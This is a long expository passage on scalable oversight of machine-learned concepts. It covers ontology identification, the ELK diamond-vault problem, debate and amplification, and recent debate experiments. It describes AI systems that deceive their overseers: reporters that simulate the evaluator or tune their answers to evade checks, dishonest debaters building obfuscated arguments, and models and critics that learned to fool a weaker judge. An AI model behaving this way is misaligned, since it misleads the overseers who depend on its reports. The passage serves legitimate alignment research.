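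People who don't explain a concept may still have learned it. In each generation that learned from the machines or their successors, only about 30% to 50% of Brinkmann's players wrote down the strategy of accepting losses. The grandmasters got better at puzzles whose common theme even Schut and colleagues found hard to state.

Performance on new cases is better evidence if the cases are well chosen. A member of Kim's audience asked how to stop people from replacing a new concept with a simpler one, as they do when they misread p-values. Kim had no answer. It may help to test people on cases where the two concepts lead to different answers. Suppose K and internal resistance are either both high or both low in 90% of cells. An engineer who has only learned to read resistance will get about 90% of a random sample right, but will get every cell wrong in a test drawn from the other 10%.

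Someone who has grasped K should also be able to correctly predict what would raise or lower it when the company tries it. They should know roughly where K stops working, such as in cells with a different electrolyte. They should be able to do this without the system's help, preferably some weeks after the lesson. The company could test an explanation of K in the same way, by giving one group of engineers the system's explanation and another group an equally fluent but false one, then comparing how well they do on cells where K and resistance disagree. If the groups do equally well, the engineers have learned nothing useful about K from the system's explanation.

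Present evidence suggests that people can learn some machine concepts in time, but nobody has tested the ones that would worry an overseer most. Nobody has tried to teach people a concept like the uninterpreted pendulum variables. Even in the chess study, the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles after their lessons. Kim says coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching such players one new thing, and an overseer with a launch date may not have that long.

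## Ontology identification: finding familiar concepts in an unfamiliar model

An overseer who cannot learn a machine's concept in time can still ask the machine about something familiar, such as whether a battery pack will catch fire. The answer is only useful if something in the machine's model corresponds to "fire" and somebody has found it. This is the problem of ontology identification. Alignment researchers often introduce it with the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

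Suppose programmers want an agent to maximise the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They know about atoms but not about what is inside them. Their agent represents each atom as a number for its element, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so they tell it to maximise the number of 6s whose lists contain four other 6s. The agent then learns quantum physics and replaces its model with one that describes fields. The new model predicts far better, but it has no 6s, so the goal no longer specifies what the agent should do.

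A chemist who learned that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it would keep using the concept of carbon. It is hard to write a general rule that would make a program do the same. Some cases also require a decision that physical facts don't determine. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, so the people who set the goal have to decide whether it counts toward that goal.

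The obvious workarounds fail. An agent that maximises the number of diamonds its camera shows can put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera. An agent that can only believe in simple atoms might explain quantum experiments by supposing that it lives in a universe of simple atoms where a giant computer is simulating quantum physics. It would then try to make diamonds in that universe.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave an early formal statement of the problem. Suppose an agent has a function U that scores the states of its old model. If a map φ translates each state s of the new model into an old state, or into probabilities over several old states, the agent can score s by U(φ(s)). To find φ, de Blanc looked for a pair of maps, φ and one from old states to new ones, that lets each model simulate the other. If a new state is translated into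 the old model, and the old model's prediction of an action's result is translated back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

In a small test of de Blanc's method, an agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believed had four squares, then learned that the corridor had five. The method matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. This result is sensible, but de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The example is also easy, because the agent can identify its goal from one sensor reading and nothing in the corridor interferes with the sensor.

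### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a version of the problem that centers on interference with sensors. Its example is an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor uses a camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions that lead to video people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks perfect.

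To predict that video, the predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe.

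| Case | In training? | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | In the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Yes | Gone | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Fake picture with a visible tear | Yes | Gone | Torn picture | No | No |
| Perfect fake picture | No | Gone | Diamond | No | Yes |

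The two reporters agree on every training case, so their training scores are the same. Adding the perfect fake to the training data would make things worse, because people would label it "yes" and the direct translator would lose points for correctly answering "no".

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which one player proposes a method and the other tries to describe a plausible situation where it produces a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, so the counterexamples show that a method can fail but are little evidence of how often it would. Christiano put the chance that some method passes this test at perhaps 50%.

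### Three attempts at better labels

For most of the report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables (nodes) joined by probabilistic links. People have a node for "diamond", but the predictor may not have one.

One proposal gets labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The watchers happen to think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, see no sign of them, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the watchers then gets the answer wrong in training.

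But another reporter could check for all 100 flaws. It would get the training cases right while still reasoning only with concepts people have, so it would miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about.

In the next proposal, people first learn about transistors, with AI assistants helping them run experiments and improve their theories until they can label such attacks correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and that methods for supervising them, such as debate, work. Their counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a network through many small adjustments that reduce its error, whether or not anyone understands them, while scientists mostly make changes they understand. Teaching people everything the predictor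 has learned might therefore take much more computation than training the predictor did.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses protein folding as an example. A system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a successor to AlphaFold that only predicts the shape. The report seeks a method that adds little to the cost of training, because developers might otherwise skip it, so humans can be taught new concepts only until the budget runs out. A reporter that uses the best human concepts available by then would pass every test and miss anything those concepts don't cover.

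A more careful premise is that overseers cannot learn a machine's concepts with the time and resources available. This is plausible but unproven. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might still find a good argument that groups of people could learn anything gradient descent can.

The last of the three proposals, imitative generalisation, searches for the better theory directly. A network learns to estimate what a person with AI help would predict after adopting any given change to their own model of the world. The search then looks for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. People adopt that change and use it to label the training cases.

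That would work well if the winning change added facts about transistors and left "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the model that predicts best may have no node for "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say where the diamond was. Worse, the search might keep a node labeled "diamond" but change what it stands for, perhaps without anyone noticing.

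Christiano and colleagues worry that an AI's model of the world may be messy, with working parts that are not abstractions a person would recognise, at a higher or a lower level. They saw signs of this in the language models of 2021, which contained some structures that people could recognise and many that they could not. They are less worried about the usual example of a mismatch, in which a machine represents the world as atoms or strings while people think in terms of solid objects, and they doubt that it will happen.

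### Whether the right match would be obvious

Even then, Christiano and colleagues think people might not be stuck. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, with enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves walking around. Discovering that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to people and chairs might take only a few years, because everything might "click into place" once someone found the right match. If people could recognise a correct match quickly, they could use that ability to train the reporter.

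Something like this has happened with ancient scripts. In 1952 Michael Ventris proposed sounds for the signs of Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece. With these sounds, the tablets could be read as an early form of Greek. The next year the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried the sounds on a tablet that Ventris had not seen. The text next to drawings of three-legged pots read "ti-ri-po-de", and the words beside other vessels gave the right number of handles. Most specialists were soon convinced.

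The tablet was good evidence because Ventris had settled on the sounds before he saw the drawings. Somebody who knew no Linear B could have looked at the same drawings and said "tripod". A human simulator would pass a test of its answers in much the same way, by working them out from what the people checking can see. So a feeling that everything fits is good evidence only if the reporter could not have got its answers from what people check them against. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with the hope either. They want a description of how people would recognise a correct match in any model they might be given, and nobody has supplied one.

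### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If developers cannot use the labels to tell the two reporters apart, they could try to penalise some other feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything, while a direct translator for "diamond" only needs to find diamonds.

Translation gets more complicated as the predictor gets larger. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. Suppose its inhabitants can only see how many cells are alive in each large block, and talk about objects that drift or flicker, while the predictor tracks individual cells. To find an object, a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so a pattern with ten times as many cells needs a description about ten times as long. The rules for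 how objects behave need not grow nearly as fast. For large enough objects, the human simulator would be a simpler program than the direct translator. Penalties for slow reporters can fail for a similar reason.

A more sophisticated penalty targets odd patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera to make everything look fine. Some action sequences read one memory location repeatedly. People can see this but don't consider it important. It raises the chance of tampering to 49%, and the predictor's calculations reflect this.

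In those cases the camera shows the diamond about half the time. A human simulator still treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of cases, and hardly ever both together. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. A direct translator would report tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and reporting one would not make it less likely to report the other. People could therefore detect the human simulator without knowing why the memory reads matter.

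This is one of the more promising ideas in the report because it uses a fact that people can observe but cannot explain. But a bad reporter could learn which patterns people check for and adjust its answers to fit. Christiano and colleagues think this would probably take less computation than honest translation in some situations, but say their argument is far from conclusive.

### Finding an old concept and validating a new one

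Finding "diamond" in a machine's model is a different task from judging whether a concept the machine introduced is any good. Christiano and colleagues only try to find familiar concepts. They want answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, and they explicitly exclude explaining new concepts.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. The system need not teach them about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, it should ideally report that miasma was present, because the overseers use that word for whatever makes people fall ill together. If somebody poisoned the guests, it should report that there was no miasma. The overseers would learn something useful from either answer, even though their theory is wrong. But Christiano and colleagues admit that "miasma"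 is too vague for them to require this of a system.

Evaluating the battery company's K is a separate task from ontology identification. The engineers could validate K and still not know whether the system predicts that the new packs will catch fire, and they could find the part of the network that represents fire without ever learning what K is.

Validating a new concept helps people find an old one when the old concept depends on the new one and people can measure the old one separately. Once physicists took the idea of moving molecules seriously, they could look for temperature in a description that mentioned only molecules. They found that the temperature of a gas is proportional to its molecules' average kinetic energy, which they could check because they already had thermometers. Similarly, if chemists established that K measures the growth of metal filaments inside a cell, the engineers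 would know where in the model to look for short circuits, and therefore for fires.

Validation doesn't help when it relies on the same sensors that are in doubt. In the vault, the concept "what the camera will show" does very well on most tests, because it predicts new footage and would do so in other vaults with other cameras. Anyone who mistook it for the concept "diamond" would have built a human simulator.

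Finding an old concept in a model can also help people validate a new one. With a reliable translator for "fire", the engineers could get the system's predictions about fires in thousands of imaginary packs, some with high K and some with low K. This would be much cheaper than building thirty million packs, and the engineers could use the predictions to choose which designs to test first. They would still have to test some, because a direct translator reports what the model represents, and the model may be wrong.

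Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers about familiar things are enough for safety. If a system can reliably tell people whether they are alive, healthy and in control of their lives, they can postpone harder questions until they have learned more. But Christiano and colleagues admit that this leaves a gap. For example, a brilliant marketer might pick a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, without any single event along the way looking wrong to the viewer.

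They tentatively suggest comparing the advertisement with others the viewer might just as easily have seen. If nearly all the other possible versions of the viewer think paperclips are a poor goal, the one who disagrees has probably been influenced in a way the viewer would not want. This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works, but it does require good predictions about many things that never happened, and they are unsure whether a system could make such predictions.

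### Learning from people who are mistaken

People sometimes reward a system for something it did not do. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to make use of such feedback by modelling what the person believed at the time. They describe each event by the strengths of its features, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A person gives each feature an unknown weight, R₁, R₂ and so on, and the true value of the event to that person is

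λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

But the person gives a score to the event they think they saw. If they believe that its features have strengths ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the score is

ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Somebody who knows the ε's can work out the weights from the scores and then apply them to what really happened.

One of their examples concerns computer code with four features: a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. A reviewer scores four pieces of code. One is valid but has a vulnerability, so its features are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the reviewer misses the vulnerability and sees (0, 0, 0, 1). The reviewer believes none of the four has a vulnerability, so the reviewer's scores are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including one that rewards them.

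Suppose a fifth piece has the same features as the one with the missed vulnerability, but this time the reviewer notices the vulnerability and gives the piece −9 instead of +1. Validity then has a weight of 1 and a vulnerability has a weight of −10, so the piece with the missed vulnerability is also worth −9. The reviewer's mistake does no harm as long as somebody knows they made it.

Lang and Forré prove a general condition for this to work. If nobody knows anything about the weights in advance, the ambiguity about the value of events disappears if and only if the true features of every possible event are a linear combination of feature lists that the person believed in, meaning that adding and subtracting multiples of those lists can produce them.

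Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person uses, so Lang and Forré also show when a larger set can take its place. A linear translation must exist from the larger set to the person's own features, and it must give the right result both for what happened and for what the person believed. The larger set must itself leave no ambiguity. They see sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract readable features from a language model's internal activity with a linear map, as a hint that such translations exist. Their proposal for building the larger set from existing AI models is preliminary, and they report no experiment with it.

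In the vault example, this approach could learn what people want. From clumsy thefts, the system could learn that people dislike losing the diamond, then apply that lesson to a theft nobody noticed. But it would need the true features of that theft, including the fact that the diamond was gone. The theory assumes that a linear translation can supply them. Such a translation may not exist if "diamond" is a very complicated function of what goes on inside the model, as Christiano and colleagues fear.

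### A proof with shared variables

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest reporter. They represent the world and the system's beliefs about it as networks of causally linked variables. An answer is honest if the system considers it the most probable. An evaluator rewards the system for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

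If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that always earns as much reward as possible, even when conditions change, will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well in training may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

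The second theorem makes the table's point about the vault rigorous, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It does not show that the bad outcome is likely, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the system or favor one kind of reporter for some other reason.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the people have the same variables. Both have one for "diamond", and a question about diamonds refers to it unambiguously. The proof therefore does not cover ontology mismatch, but it shows that the choice between a translator and a simulator is a problem even when people and machines have identical concepts. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the system's model. The miasma example is an attempt to answer that, and it works only because something in the world roughly fits the overseers' word.

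### Whether human concepts are easy to find

There is a good case that none of this will matter much, because capable models will contain human concepts in a form that is easy to find. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already narrowed down what it might refer to. Researchers have also found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks, including AlphaZero's, and can often merge separate networks or graft part of one onto another.

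Wentworth and Lorell then prove conditions under which a translation must exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Anyone who knows either hidden variable must learn nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses.

She has that guarantee exactly when she could also work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. She needs this because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each accounts for the whole connection between them. The condition is also enough, because anything she could work out from each observation separately is information they share, and Bob's variable has to contain all of that.

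Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like Alice's a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Someone can work out the temperature from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

If "diamond" is a natural latent, any machine that explains the same observations must contain it in some form, however strange its other concepts are. But Wentworth and Lorell note that a given set of observations may have no natural latent, and that the interesting examples are usually approximate. Their theorems allow for small errors, measured in bits of uncertainty. Suppose a perfect fake accounts for one in every thousand cases in which the camera shows a diamond. The camera then leaves an average of only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there.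 A translation with an error that small could still be wrong about every perfect fake.

The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. To use it, someone has to find it and distinguish it from other candidates. A model trained on human writing probably represents diamonds, but it also has to represent what people say and believe about diamonds, and in ordinary cases the two match. A feature that is active whenever a diamond is on the screen could therefore represent either one.

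To find out whether a feature follows the diamond or only a picture of it, the researcher could hide the real diamond behind a convincing picture and see how the feature responds. This is the human operator's method, and it has the same limit. It works for any trick the researcher can think of, but the feature might still follow the picture when the trick depends on something no person knows.

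## Debate and other scalable oversight methods applied to unfamiliar concepts

An overseer who cannot think of a way to expose a bad report could ask another AI system to find one. Scalable oversight methods use AI systems in this way, and many divide a hard question into parts that a person can judge.

### Dividing a question

The simplest version is factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a human splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. If a subtask is still too hard, somebody splits it again, which creates a tree of subtasks whose answers are passed back up. Iterated amplification replaces most of the people with a model. Beth Barnes, who has worked on both methods, explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger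 task and passes the parts to the model, and a second model learns to imitate that whole team. Each repetition produces a model that does the work of a deeper tree.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to take turns making short statements until a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. A debate covers only part of the tree of possible arguments. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the calculation until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

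In an early test of debate by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when debating agents picked the pixels. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a short proof.

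Both methods assume that the hard question breaks into parts that a person can judge in familiar terms. The judge can look up the library version, for example, but would have nothing to look up if the last disagreement were about whether the battery company's K is high in cell 12. The debaters could try to solve this by defining K, and then defining the terms in that definition, until they reach terms the judge knows.

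### A definition six levels deep

Suppose K is high exactly when five conditions hold, and each condition uses a term the engineers lack. Five more conditions define each of those terms, and so on to a depth of six, where every statement is about something an engineer can measure, such as a voltage. The full definition ends in 5⁶ = 15,625 such statements. At a minute each, checking them all for one cell would take 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks.

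A debate follows one path of six steps. The first system claims that K is high in cell 12. The second says that one of the five conditions for this fails. The first replies that this condition's own five conditions all hold, and the second disputes one of those. After six such choices, they disagree about a single voltage, which an engineer measures. By then the engineer has seen 30 statements and understood only the last five. If the second system is right about the voltage, every claim above it on the path is also false, because each one required all five of its conditions to hold.

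The saving grows with the size of the tree. Nine steps would be enough for a tree of almost two million statements. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the general case by counting the fewest bits of a debate that a judge must inspect, and finds that even complex tasks need very few.

But one path is enough only if the honest side can identify the faulty step. Suppose exactly one of the 15,625 statements is false, and the second system has the same chance of choosing the right branch at every level.

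| Chance of choosing the right branch | Chance of reaching the false statement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 20% (guessing) | 0.0064% |

If a false claim about K always made at least a tenth of the measurable statements false, nobody would need to choose carefully which statements to check. An engineer who checked 30 at random would find a false one about 96% of the time.

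Some concepts have no such tree. "Mass" and "force", for example, can be defined in terms of each other, so a debater who followed their definitions might never reach a familiar statement. The definition can also be wrong. If K is whatever the company's network computes, then "K is high exactly when these five conditions hold" is a claim about the network, and K could still be low even if every voltage were as the system said.

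### When neither side can find the fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played all the parts and the debaters argued about physics problems too hard for the judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

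For example, fast tests can show that the product of two enormous primes is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater who says that the number is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one divides it again, and the judge almost always ends up checking a true claim.

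Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest debater can construct such an argument in other subjects. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They use this claim to support their answer, then support the claim in the same way. In a version that uses only formal logic, two rounds leave four claims, exactly one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds would leave 1,024 claims. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they had been studying.

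A judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments from the same project already had about 30 steps each when the debaters had written out less than half of each argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a fault when the argument is wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many faults to make it fail.

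Unfamiliar concepts make the problem worse. An expert's "more sophisticated concepts" allow a much shorter argument than one a layperson can follow, and the expert may trust those concepts from experience. The layperson's version can have a completely different structure, so knowing the answer doesn't help the expert find the fault in it. In the battery case, the second system might detect that K is low in cell 12 without evaluating the 15,625 statements. That would establish that one of them was false, but not identify which. The debate works if the tree follows the system's own reasoning steps, but there is no reason to expect this of a concept that a network learned from data.

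### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the fault. A prover system breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator system gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In each round, the prover is rewarded if it correctly predicted how the estimator's new probabilities would differ from the old one. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds carry larger rewards so that an honest prover can make up for earlier losses.

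Suppose the K tree contains one false statement that neither system can locate. The estimator assigns each of the first five conditions an 80% chance of being true, with exactly one of them false. If the prover bets that 80% is too low and a judge settles the bet immediately, the prover gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimate rises to 96% at the next level, and at the last level the estimate for a true statement is too low by only 1 part in 15,625. The prover therefore can't expect to profit from a fault that neither system can find.

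Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- An honest prover can beat any estimator if it can correctly answer every subclaim and if its breakdown is stable.
- Whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator can keep its average reward close to what its share of correct answers would earn, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

Calling the estimator's computation "comparable" assumes that the number of subclaims, q, is small and fixed. The bound on that computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is already 32,768 for five subclaims. The guarantees also concern average rewards in training, so a judge could still get a particular case wrong.

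A breakdown is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. Suppose that two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who then joined the project corrected it.)

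When all the conditions hold, the definition of K is about as unstable as a breakdown into five parts can be, because a fault in any one of them changes the answer. Its ρ is therefore 5. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the depth. For K, with a depth of 6, that is 5⁶ = 15,625, which is no better than choosing branches at random. If K were instead a cluster, high whenever at least three of five conditions held, and all five held at every level, ρ would be 5/3 and the figure would be about 21. The method therefore suits concepts with many overlapping signs better than concepts with strict definitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues distinguish similarly between noisy scientific evidence and mathematical proof, and suggest using Lean for the mathematical subclaims.

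When the only available breakdown is unstable, the protocol rejects the prover's claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. This is correct when the claim is that a design is safe, but if the system is warning that the new packs will catch fire, rejecting a true claim is dangerous. The honest prover must also know the answer to every subclaim in the human-readable breakdown, and it may not when the concept is unfamiliar.

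There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to use the protocol on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still found that the incentives went wrong.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Experiments with ordinary debate are further along. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known developments in science and technology, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

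Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, figures that fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. That is a real improvement, but the final score is not clearly better than tossing a coin. In a comparison called consultancy, in which one copy of the model argued for a single answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Small groups whose votes were weighted by confidence did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance.

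In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles were correct. Adding a critic that was free to agree with the answer helped in three of five pairings. In those three, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than with consultancy on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The critic also recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. With only five pairings, this pattern is more plausible than established.

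Both of those experiments used debate only to judge answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it for training, as the original proposal intended. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge, Flash Lite, that had no access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

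The critic also learned to fool the judge. It wrote in capitals about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, and in early runs it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. This limit might also exclude good explanations, especially for a concept like K, because a critic could easily use all 150 words defining its terms.

None of these experiments gave the judge a new concept. Carro and colleagues gave people unfamiliar facts, but anyone can grasp what mirror life is from one sentence. In the earlier *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges couldn't read the story that the debaters could, but they knew all the words in it. The mathematics problems used concepts that the judge model already had. The visual puzzles come closest because each has a hidden rule that may be new to the judge, but someone who knows the rule can state it in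 terms of colours and shapes.

### An experiment with a new concept

Researchers could test debate on the double pendulum from the Columbia study, whose network found state variables that nobody could interpret. The questions would use familiar terms, such as whether the lower arm will swing over the top within two seconds, and a video would show the correct answer to each. The debaters would be AI systems that predict these answers much better with the network's variables than with angles and velocities.

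The researchers would divide people into five groups. The first would answer alone, and the second would hear from one consultant. The third would read debates in familiar vocabulary only. The fourth would read debates that used the new variables and defined them along one path, as in the K example. The fifth would read the same debates as the fourth after an afternoon of lessons on the variables. If each person answered one question, about 150 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% accuracy.

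If the fourth group did as well as the fifth, judges would not need to possess the concept. If only the fifth did well, decomposition would be a poor substitute for teaching judges the concept. In some debates, the researchers should also substitute a variable that tracks only the camera's position, to test whether debaters can persuade judges to accept an artefact. They should plant a false statement in a definition and measure how often the honest debater chooses the right branch at each level, which would show where real systems fall in the table above.

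### Assistants that possess the concept

An overseer could give up on understanding K and rely on AI assistants that do understand it. This naturally extends amplification, in which a team can know something that no single member knows. Some researchers want to avoid this. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, hopes that every answer people rely on will rest on a case in which a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". By contrast, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the Google DeepMind experiment, that humans would design the rules of the debate and audit the results rather than evaluate the outputs directly.

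When people use assistants, they have to decide whether to trust an assistant's judgement of K instead of judging K themselves. This is sometimes easier, because an engineer can test an assistant, like K itself, by scoring its forecasts of battery failures, and can choose an assistant that learned from different data. But the assistant is then the judge, and the DeepMind experiment shows that a stronger system can learn to exploit an AI judge. Barnes has also pointed out that amplification has its own version of obfuscated arguments. Someone can split a question into a tree of subquestions that includes some the model cannot answer, and people cannot always tell this tree from a good one without expanding all of it. Christiano and colleagues argue that ontology mismatch would remain even if the assistants were honest and competent.

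As with repeated tests, adding more assistants helps only if their errors differ. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. Copies of one assistant that all learned K from the company's data would probably make the same errors about K, including any confusion between K and the test chamber.

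The engineers could audit a sample of an assistant's judgements. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the assistant was wrong less than about 1% of the time on similar cases. But they can only audit cases where they can find out the answer, and a human simulator would pass the same audit.

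## How the validation of AI-proposed concepts could be organised

An overseer can use an audit to assess an assistant's current performance, but a new concept may need years of checks by people in several laboratories. Until those checks are finished, people need a way to refer to the concept without implying that anyone has accepted it, a problem microbiologists have had for decades.

### Provisional names

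A new species of bacterium normally gets a valid name only if its discoverers deposit a living culture that other researchers can obtain. Most bacteria have never grown in a pure culture, and researchers know many of them only from DNA in soil, water or tissue. In 1994 the microbiologists Murray and Schleifer proposed a provisional status for uncultured bacteria, *Candidatus*. The word goes in front of an ordinary Latin name.

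*International Code of Nomenclature of Prokaryotes. Prokaryotic Code (2025 Revision)* (Oren, Arahal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules, which require every Candidatus species to have a "type" that fixes what the name refers to. The preferred type is a living culture that falls short of the usual requirements, followed by a preserved specimen, a genome sequence and, last, the sequence of a single gene. Microbiologists can later replace the type with a better one if they publish their reasons.

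A Candidatus name has priority over later Candidatus names for the same organism. Since January 2025, anyone who grows the organism and formally names it has normally had to keep the Candidatus name. But a Candidatus name cannot displace a valid one, and under the code such names "still have no standing". Even a valid name does not certify that a species is real, because the code lets microbiologists decide where one species ends and another begins.

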